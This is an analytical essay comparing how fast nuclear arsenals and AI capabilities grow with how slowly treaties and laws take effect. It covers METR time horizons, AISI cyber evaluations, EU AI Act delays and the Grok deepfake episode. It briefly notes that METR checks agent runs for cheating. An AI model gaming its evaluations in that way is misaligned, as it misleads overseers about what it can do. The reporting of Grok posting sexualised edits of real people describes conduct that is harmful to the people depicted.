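The first three rows below and the American figure for 1986 come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who spent decades estimating the size of nuclear arsenals, compiled this table of yearly figures, and CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition, republished it. The Soviet figure for 1986 comes from Vaynman and Williams's *Nuclear Numbers, Then and Now* (2005), and the world figure for that year from CSIS's *Global Nuclear Warhead Totals*. The 2026 row comes from Kristensen, Korda and colleagues' *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (2025),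 which they have since updated.

| Year | World | United States | Soviet Union / Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 374 | 369 | 5 |
| 1960 | 22,069 | 20,434 | 1,605 |
| 1963 | 33,977 | 29,459 | 4,238 |
| 1986 | about 65,000 | 24,401 | about 40,700 |
| 2026 | 9,745 | 3,700 | 4,400 |

The average growth rate over a span of *n* years is (end/start)^(1/n) − 1, which gives:

| Span | World | United States | Soviet Union / Russia |
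|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | +50% a year | +49% | +78% |
| 1960–1963 | +15% | +13% | +38% |
| 1963–1986 | +2.9% | −0.8% | +10.3% |
| 1986–2026 | −4.6% | −4.6% | −5.4% |

Some sources put the 1986 peak at about 64,000 or 65,000 warheads and others at about 70,000, mainly because they count different things. A stockpile includes only the warheads the armed forces hold for possible use, while a total inventory also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Kristensen and colleagues give a peak of about 70,300 for the inventory. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026) mixes the two, leaving retired warheads out of each country's figure but including them in the world total.

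The older table seems to switch from one count to the other partway down. Its Soviet column climbs by fewer than 2,000 warheads a year in the early 1980s, reaches 39,197 in 1985, then jumps to exactly 45,000 in 1986 and falls in round thousands after that. The Soviet Union almost certainly didn't build 5,800 extra warheads in a year, so the later figures probably include retired ones, as the 2009 figures do according to the note on the table's last row. The choice of count has little effect on the long-run rate. World growth from 1963 is 3.2% a year with the higher count and 2.9% with the lower one.

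Growth slowed abruptly around the time of the treaty, which could look like an effect of the ban. The yearly figures don't support that reading. The US stockpile grew by about 5,600 warheads in 1959, 3,300 in 1962, 2,100 in 1963, 900 in 1965 and almost none in 1966. It was slowing well before the treaty and continued to slow at much the same pace after it. The Soviet stockpile grew by about 900 warheads in 1963 and by similar numbers in each of the next three years, then faster, up to a maximum of about 2,500 in 1979. (The Soviet numbers are outside estimates, so their smoothness may owe something to the people who drew the curve.)

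The world total of nuclear warheads fell slightly between 1967 and 1969, because the United States was retiring warheads faster than the Soviet Union was adding them. It rose again in the 1970s.

The size of a stockpile also depends on how long its owner keeps old weapons. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimate that the United States had built more than 66,500 warheads since 1945 and the Soviet Union and Russia about 55,000. By these estimates, the American stockpile at its peak held a little under half of all the warheads the country ever built, compared with about three-quarters for the Soviet stockpile. If the estimates are roughly right, the Soviet arsenal became the larger of the two partly because Moscow discarded old warheads more slowly.

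### More warheads on the same missiles

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I Interim Agreement, which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles (silos in the ground or tubes in submarines) for five years. Just as the 1963 test ban had still allowed underground tests, the agreement did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry.

The United States began deploying missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs, in 1970. A missile with MIRVs releases several warheads in flight and sends each to a different target. The Minuteman III carried three, so 550 silos could hold 1,650 warheads. The Poseidon missile usually carried about ten, and the 31 submarines that received it had 496 tubes, enough for nearly 5,000 warheads. Soviet MIRVs followed in the mid-1970s. The biggest Soviet missile, the SS-18, carried up to ten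 warheads, so its 308 silos could hold more than 3,000, although SALT I counted only the silos.

MIRVs required compact warheads, and American designers developed theirs with the help of underground tests after 1963. These tests, which the 1963 treaty allowed, helped to undermine the second treaty.

The American total fell from about 27,900 in 1972 to 24,300 in 1980 as the military retired thousands of short-range and air-defence weapons, even though the number of missile warheads that could reach the Soviet Union rose steeply. The Soviet total doubled over the same years, but MIRVs account for only part of that increase, since many of the new warheads were for shorter-range weapons that SALT I didn't cover either.

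Military interest was one reason the two treaties left such gaps. The Americans led in MIRVs in 1972 and were in no hurry to give them up. Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side, told reporters in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about their consequences. In both treaties, the governments also limited activities that they could check from outside each other's territory. Aircraft could collect debris from an atmospheric test, and satellites could count silos, but nobody could reliably identify a small underground explosion from abroad or see how many warheads sat under a missile's nose cone. The activities that were easiest to verify were also the ones both sides could most readily replace.

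### Fallout fell quickly

The test ban was much more effective against fallout than against the growth of arsenals. Large explosions in the air throw radioactive material into the stratosphere, and most of it comes down within a few years. Strontium-90, which children took in with milk, was the most notorious component because the body treats it like calcium and stores it in bone.

The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation compiled measurements of strontium-90 from stations around the world. The amount settling on the northern hemisphere each year peaked in 1963. It was about a third below that peak in 1964, some 70% below it in 1965 and more than 90% below it by 1967. The stratosphere needs many decades to get rid of CFCs, but it cleared this fallout in about four years because particles sink and wash out in rain once they reach the lower atmosphere.

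Carbon-14 left the air more slowly. The tests had nearly doubled its concentration in the northern atmosphere by 1963–64. About half of the excess had gone by the early 1970s and about nine-tenths by 2000. The oceans and plants absorbed it, and carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, which contains no carbon-14, diluted what remained. Almost none of the carbon-14 decayed, because its half-life is about 5,700 years.

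Strontium-90 stays in the soil much longer than in the air. Its half-life is about 29 years, so a little over a fifth of what fell in 1963 still exists. Strontium-90 and other fallout also caused cancers that appeared later. Burr and Montford cite a tentative 2001 US government finding that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

Fallout would have dropped in 1964 even without the treaty, because the Soviet Union had carried out its last atmospheric test in December 1962 and the United States had ended its tests in the Pacific the month before. But the two countries had also paused testing in 1958, without a treaty, and that pause ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union began a series of tests that included a bomb of more than 50 megatons (50 million tonnes of TNT). The treaty prevented a repeat, and the three countries that negotiated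 it have kept to the ban for 63 years. France and China refused to sign and continued testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980, though on a much smaller scale.

Burr and Montford call the treaty a public health success that also helped the arms race by making underground tests routine. I think both judgements are right. Judged by strontium-90 levels alone, the policy would have looked like a triumph by 1967, but it had almost no visible effect on the number of warheads.

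### Momentum or decisions?

An arsenal can't grow once governments stop adding to it, and many of the weapons need regular upkeep to work. Tritium, the hydrogen isotope that boosts the explosion in most modern designs, decays by more than 5% a year.

Some of the American growth after 1963 may have come from factories finishing earlier orders. According to Norris and Kristensen, the US stockpile grew by about 2,600 warheads between 1963 and its peak in 1966. (Vaynman and Williams give a slightly lower peak for the same year, while US government figures released in 2010 put the peak at 31,255 in 1967.) President Johnson cut enriched uranium production by a quarter in January 1964, two or three years before the stockpile peaked. The timing suggests that the cut may have helped end the growth, though a country can keep building warheads from material it already has.

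Nearly all the growth in the twenty years after 1966 was Soviet, and it happened because Soviet leaders repeatedly chose to build more weapons, not because of existing orders. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had given them a reason. The United States had about eight times as many warheads at the time, and the Soviet Union had to back down. Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, reportedly told an American negotiator soon afterwards that the Americans would never be able to force his country to do that again. This kind of rivalry can look like momentum, because each side's weapons give the other a reason to build.

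Advocates of MIRVs had argued that the United States needed them to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted those defences to almost nothing, but the United States deployed MIRVs anyway. By then, laboratories, contractors and military services had invested years in the programme. This can fairly be called institutional inertia, although officials could still have cancelled the missiles.

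The total explosive power of the American arsenal peaked before Kennedy signed the treaty, while the number of warheads was still rising. According to figures the US Department of Energy declassified in 1994, the arsenal's total yield fell from about 20,500 megatons in 1960 to around 16,000 in 1963, while the number of warheads rose by more than 40%. The average yield per warhead fell from about one megaton to a little over half a megaton because the military was replacing huge bombs with smaller weapons for missiles. The danger did not necessarily fall in proportion to the megatons, since several small warheads can do more damage than a single large one with the same total yield.

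### Whether the treaty led to later limits

Defenders of the test ban usually credit it with the agreements that followed. It was the first major arms control agreement between the superpowers, and *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* (Gerber, 2023) describes it as precedent-setting. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which commits most countries never to acquire nuclear weapons, refers to the test ban in its preamble. SALT I followed in 1972, and a 1974 agreement limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, and although it has never entered into force, only North Korea has tested since 1998.

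The opposite argument is that the treaty removed the public pressure that might have produced a better agreement. People had marched against fallout more than against warheads. The National Academies observe that once the fallout stopped, demand for a complete ban weakened, and the governments made little serious effort to negotiate one for the next 14 years. They tried during Carter's presidency and solved most of the technical problems, including inspections, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended any prospect of agreement.

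Neither account is easy to test, because treaties that follow one another may have a common cause. The fright of the Cuban crisis could explain several of them. The most concrete link I can see is verification. Under both the test ban and SALT I, countries relied entirely on their own means of observation, without inspectors. That experience made it easier to sign agreements and, as with MIRVs, harder to make them cover everything. The critics have better evidence on a complete test ban, because the loss of interest in one after 1963 is well documented. I would give the 1963 treaty modest credit for arms control in general.

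### The fall after 1986

Once the superpowers decided to shrink their arsenals, they did it fast. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a whole class of delivery systems. In the autumn of 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar withdrawals within days. The American stockpile fell 38%, from about 21,000 warheads in 1990 to 13,100 in 1993. This drop came before the START I treaty, which cut long-range weapons, entered into force in December 1994.

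Most of the reductions happened in the 1990s, a point Kristensen and colleagues raise against officials, who often attribute them to arms control agreements. Kristensen and Norris add that the agreements have generally not required anyone to destroy a warhead. The treaties limited missiles, bombers and deployed warheads. Governments then chose to dismantle much of what they no longer needed, probably more because the Cold War had ended than because of any treaty.

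Dismantling warheads also takes years. At the start of 2026, about 2,400 of the world's 12,187 warheads were retired and awaiting dismantlement. Russia had about 1,020 of these and dismantles an estimated 50 to 200 a year, so dismantling them all would take between 5 and 20 years even if it retired no more. The United States also keeps roughly 20,000 plutonium cores from warheads it has dismantled.

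The total number of nuclear weapons is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling this backlog of retired weapons. The number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). China accounts for much of the increase. CSIS estimates that China had 250 warheads in 2014 and 500 in 2024, and Kristensen and colleagues estimate 620 for 2026. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI expects new warheads to outnumber dismantled ones soon, which would make the total rise too.

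### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that, for the first time since 1972, no treaty limits the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the world's two largest. New START had allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, 700 deployed launchers and 800 launchers in all. Russia had stopped exchanging data under the treaty in 2023.

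President Putin had offered to keep to the central limits for another year. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that President Trump did not take up the offer and said he wanted talks that included China. Russian officials then said they would observe the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. That leaves the limits in place for now, but without inspections or legal force.

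Both countries could raise their deployed numbers without building a single new warhead, because they hold large reserves and many of their missiles carry fewer warheads than they could. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how much the United States could add and how long it would take:

| Where the warheads would go | Possible addition | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers | up to 800 | days or weeks for those stored at the bases |
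| Submarine missiles | 400–500 realistically, 800–900 at most | many months |
| Land-based missiles | up to 400 | several years for the part that needs reopened silos |

Russia could add perhaps 400 warheads to its land-based missiles, 200 to 300 to its submarines and hundreds more to its bombers. If Russia and the United States both added as many warheads as they could, their deployed forces could nearly double, though the Federation of American Scientists considers this highly unlikely. A partial increase would be easy to start and would quickly provoke a response from the other country.

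Negotiating a replacement treaty would take far longer than loading weapons onto a bomber. In September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have started "yesterday" because the subject is so complex (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). Trump, Putin and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that a nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, and they announced no talks on limiting weapons (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China still refuses to join any such talks, saying its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

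## How far AI capabilities advance while rules are being made

AI models can improve several times over while a legislature passes one law and puts it into force. Their progress is harder to measure than the growth of CFCs or warheads because AI capability has no natural unit. The most widely used substitute is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a stated chance of success, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The time horizon of the best models has grown by a factor of three to ten a year, depending on the period.

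### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known estimates and describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and asks them to complete a set of tasks as fast as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times, or uses an expert's estimate if there is no reliable human time. An AI agent, a model with software that lets it use tools and work in many steps, then attempts each task six times. A program checks the results, and people check suspicious runs for cheating.

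METR then fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success *p* for a task that takes a person time *t*. One way to write this curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is one half for any value of *b*, so *H* is the 50% time horizon. Suppose *H* is two hours and *b* is 1. The agent then succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

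A two-hour horizon refers to the time the tasks take a person, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions, and the human comparison is somebody new to the project, such as a freelancer, so the horizon doesn't cover everything a person can do in two hours. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

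### How fast the horizon doubles

The doubling time is the time a steadily growing quantity takes to double. If it is *d* months, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in *m* months.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, slightly more than tripling each year. In January 2026 METR switched to a larger set of tasks with more long ones. According to *METR have released time horizons 1.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, this shortened the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131, or 4.3 months. The estimated horizon of the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. These changes came from the tasks and the testing software, so the choice of test alone can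 shift the estimated doubling time by a fifth.

Growth since 2024 looks faster still. Another LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, puts it at about ten times a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. A further METR update from 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reportedly gives the same doubling time.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that a separate measure, the best score on its index of many benchmarks, also began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The post on tenfold growth forecasts a slower pace from 2026 or 2027, because developers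 could raise spending on reinforcement learning very quickly only while it was a small part of their computing budget. Once it is a large part, it can grow little faster than the whole budget.

Forecasts based on the older trend have been too low so far. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after a model with a five-hour horizon. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative but warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

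An interval that wide makes it hard to infer a growth rate from two models. GPT-5 came out six months before Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 12 hours, horizons doubled every two and a half months between the two releases. If it was 5.3 hours, they doubled every five months or slightly less, and if it was 66 hours, they doubled in little more than a month.

The long-run trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is because if every task really takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles but the growth rate stays the same. The estimate could still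 understate growth if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, whose quick times would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

However, multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't add the same difficulty each time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which reanalyzes 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, finds that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this range mostly in 2023 and 2024, so the growth in the length of tasks they could complete in those years was less impressive than it looks, but this can't explain the growth since then.

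### Doubling times for hacking

A model's skill at hacking is a more direct hazard than its general skill at software work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. It uses a success rate of 80% instead of 50%.

According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete autonomously was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024. Two models it tested later, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

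These revisions change how much growth anyone planning a defence should expect. Over 16 months, the horizon grows fourfold if it doubles every eight months, and more than tenfold if it doubles every 4.7 months. A government that made a plan in November would have had to replace its main assumption three months later, long before most of the plan could take effect.

The estimate rests on limited data. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and people have actually timed just over a third of the full set. Still, the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI also applied its 80% standard to METR's software results and found a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, so two organisations using different tasks agree fairly well on the pace up to early 2026.

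AISI and METR are both running out of hard tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and its *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated within weeks of its introduction. Regulators of CFCs never had this problem, because instruments that can detect a small amount of a gas can also measure a large one.

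### Improvement without a new release

A law that applies when a company releases a model can miss later improvements to it. AISI's tests show how large these can be.

Models can do more when they are given more computation for each task. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task, so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under the limit, and it solved the sixth every time without the limit. In simulated attacks on company networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, forty times as many, and it thinks a higher limit would improve results further. Anyone who can pay for the extra computation can get more out of an existing model without waiting for the developer to release a better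 one.

Better tools have a similar effect. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it. Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed such additions in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) and found that most raised performance on a relevant benchmark by more than training with five times the computing power would have, usually at a tiny fraction of the cost. AISI deliberately uses a simple scaffold, so its figures probably understate what a determined user could achieve.

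Developers also keep training a model without changing its name. AISI tested one version of Claude Mythos Preview before its release and later received a newer one. The newer version completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

A 30% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try again. Five independent attempts at that rate give an 83% chance of at least one success. But these networks were small and had no active defenders, and the model started with access to them, so it would do worse against a well-run company.

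The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Computation from users running the model doesn't count towards this threshold. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring developers of these models to assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life. A large improvement after release should therefore lead to a new assessment, though this depends on how well the developer looks for such improvements.

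### Shorter horizons in real work

The most serious objection to time horizons is that ordinary work differs greatly from METR's tasks. OpenAI has tested this on jobs its own researchers give to AI agents. In October 2026 the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Success varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, points out that the agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

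In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used figures from OpenAI and Google to challenge all forecasts that extend METR's trend. He calculated that, for the same models at 80% success, the benchmark trend gives horizons 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. The 80% horizon inside OpenAI works out at about 12 minutes.

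Naam estimated the benchmark horizons used in those multiples from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index, not from METR's own measurements, and critics have questioned whether the index is suitable for this. They have also suggested that some of the employees' tasks were impossible and that Anthropic, which has published much less data, may be far ahead of the other two companies.

The gap between the benchmark and real work also depends on the success rate used to measure it. Agents at OpenAI reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes, but still reached 46% on tasks of two to four hours. This slow decline suggests that much of the failure has little to do with task length. For example, an agent that lacks a crucial piece of background will fail at short tasks too. Fitting the type of curve METR uses to these two points gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, 11 times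 the 80% horizon. On METR's tasks the ratio has been closer to four, so the gap would be closer to 12 times at 50% success, compared with 33 times at 80%.

The growth rate matters more than the level for how fast a legislature needs to act. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if real-work horizons double every 4.3 months, as METR's do, they reach each level about 22 months after METR's. A legislature would gain those 22 months only once, and the horizon would still grow by the same factor during any later delay.

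Naam argues that the growth is slower as well. The 80% success horizon at OpenAI rose far less between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap is widening. If that continues, the usual extrapolations greatly exaggerate how much models will improve during a long phase-in. But four months is a short record, and the success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. Agents may be improving at hard tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at easy ones.

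METR itself has reported similar weaknesses. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic checks graded it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate the newer models' evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

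METR's Progress Report says that its experiment on how much AI speeds up programmers' real work became unreliable because some programmers declined to take part or withheld the tasks they expected AI to speed up. The true speed-up was therefore probably larger than the experiment measured.

The relevant horizon depends on the hazard. A hacker can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked and can often repeat it, so benchmark results at 50% success or lower are a reasonable guide. An employer who lets AI sort job applications needs it to be right nearly every time, and nobody can check each decision automatically, so the real-work figures are a better guide. Some researchers think institutions will determine how quickly AI has effects in any case.

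### From proposal to full effect in the European Union

The AI Act will take more than seven years to go from proposal to full effect. The table shows the Act's main dates alongside METR's estimates of the longest 50% time horizon of any public model around each date.

| Date | Step | Longest time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the Act | about 10 seconds |
| July 2024 | EU publishes the final text | 10–20 minutes |
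| February 2025 | Bans on certain practices begin | under an hour |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| August 2026 | Original start of the rules for listed high-risk uses | above 16 hours, too long to measure reliably |
| December 2027 | New start of those rules | |
| August 2028 | Last rules begin, for AI in regulated products | |

The listed high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and deciding on asylum claims. Companies that supply AI for these purposes will have to manage its risks, test its accuracy, keep records and make sure a person can oversee it. The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves the details to technical standards.

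The Commission had asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to finish the standards by April 2025, but much of the work slipped into 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules, and it then missed its own deadline of February 2026 for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. An amendment in 2026 moved the start for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. The rules for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, were delayed by a year.

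The delay had a practical justification. Without standards, companies could not have known whether they complied, even if they were careful, and careless ones could have claimed compliance anyway. But the standards bodies and the Commission had known the original date since 2024. The extra months lengthened the part of the response lag between adopting a measure and bringing it into force. Better preparation could have avoided many of them.

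Slow negotiation had one benefit. The 2021 proposal regulated AI by use and had no rules for general-purpose models, but the Parliament and the member states added a chapter on them after ChatGPT appeared. A law passed in 2022 would probably have needed a major amendment straight away.

### What can change in 16 months

The formula 2^(m/d) shows how much the time horizon would grow during the postponement if each of the estimated trends continued.

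| Doubling time | Source of the estimate | Growth in 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Tenfold growth a year since 2024 | 22 times |
| 4.3 months | METR's January 2026 figures, since 2023 | 13 times |
| 4.7 months | AISI, hacking tasks | 11 times |
| 7 months | METR's original trend, since 2019 | 5 times |

If AI could do one-hour tasks at the start of the postponement, it could do 22-hour tasks by the end in the fastest case and roughly 5-hour tasks in the slowest. Revising the doubling time from 4.3 months to 3.6 raises the growth over the postponement by almost two-thirds. These figures assume that the trend holds. It might not, for instance if reinforcement learning yields less than before or if developers slow down together, as some of their leaders have proposed. If Naam is right about growth in real work, the relevant figure could be below 5 hours.

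A 22-fold increase in the length of tasks AI can do would not make AI in hiring 22 times as dangerous by December 2027. A program that ranks job applications can discriminate without being able to do long tasks, and many employers will keep using old models. The postponement leaves people without the Act's protection against existing harms, and growing AI capabilities add to the problem mainly by making new uses possible. A company that now uses AI to sort applications may by then have agents that conduct the interviews and choose whom to hire.

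The duties on general-purpose models, which are more relevant to hacking and other dangerous capabilities, took effect in August 2025, before the amendment. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break them. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

### Faster laws in California and New York

Two American states have moved much faster. California's SB 53 took just under a year from its introduction in January 2025 to its effective date of 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act will take about 22 months, from March 2025 to 1 January 2027. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, the time horizon grows about sevenfold in 12 months and 35-fold in 22.

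The two laws could move quickly because they require less. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and they must report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Companies can do both without waiting for technical standards. Disclosure doesn't stop capabilities from growing, but it gives legislators better information for the next law.

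Counting from the enacted bill's introduction also makes California look faster than it was. The legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it a month later. The state took almost two years from the introduction of SB 1047 to put any such law into force.

### Deepfakes before the compliance date

The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, shows how harm can surge during a phase-in period. The act immediately criminalized publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request, but gave them until 19 May 2026 to set up a procedure.

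In late December 2025, the social network X let users edit any posted picture with one click, using Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. Users asked Grok to undress people, mostly women, and it posted the results publicly. Grok posted roughly 4.6 million images in 11 days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of them and estimated that about 3 million of the total were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

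X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026. About a week later it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. By then, regulators in several countries had opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot. Public and official pressure therefore led X to limit the feature four months before the compliance date.

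An earlier compliance date would have prevented only part of the harm. The Act covers nudity and sexual acts, but the campaign group's count of 3 million images also included people in underwear or swimwear, so many of those images were probably outside the law. Platforms also don't have to remove an image until a victim finds it and asks them to, and other users can copy it during the 48 hours the platform has to respond.

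## How AI capabilities spread beyond the companies that built them

Rules for the leading AI developers limit a hazard only while few others can build or run an equally capable model. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have usually matched the best closed models within two to ten months. After that, many people the rules don't cover have the same capability.

### Four routes

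AI capabilities spread most quickly when a developer publishes a model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. The training may have cost many millions of dollars, but anyone can download the result for little more than the price of storage. A leak has the same effect. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on a public forum.

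Developers can also train a model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation. In March 2023, a Stanford team used 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model to turn a small LLaMA model into a passable chatbot, Alpaca, for less than $600. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that early models trained this way picked up ChatGPT's style, which at first fooled human raters, but gained little factual knowledge.

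Distillation works better with the long written reasoning that newer models produce. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also trained several much smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's own reasoning. One of the smaller models beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. Developers of closed models usually forbid customers to copy the models this way, and some hide the full reasoning, but they can't always distinguish copying from heavy ordinary use.

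Methods spread through published papers and people who change jobs. DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model described three ways to save computation. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), these let the company train the best open model of its kind at the time with a tenth of the computing power used for the next best, Llama 3. Once the paper was published, every other developer could use these methods too. Followers can also buy some of what they need. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains that leading US companies pay enormous sums for new training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, and that followers, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount. He argues that people who attribute Chinese progress mainly to distillation overlook this trade.

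Finally, capabilities spread as costs fall, even if nobody publishes or copies anything. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that competition, better chips and better algorithms cut the price of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 now will cost $100 to $200 next year. According to Epoch AI, better techniques and data alone also cut the cost of training by a factor of about three a year.

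### Wider access and a moving frontier

Cheaper training helps both the leading AI developers and those behind them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) describes two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model of a given ability. The performance effect is that each developer can train a better model for the same money. The leaders can therefore stay ahead while the capabilities they reached earlier spread to others.

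A simplified version shows how long a follower has to wait. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor *k* each year, and the follower can afford 1/*n* of the computation that the leader used for some model. The follower can match that model after *t* years, when the gains have made up the difference:

k^t = n, and therefore t = ln n / ln k

If efficiency triples each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computation can match the leader's current capabilities in about 2.1 years. This lag doesn't shrink if both budgets stay the same, because the leader benefits from the same gains. It grows if the leader's spending rises faster than the follower's.

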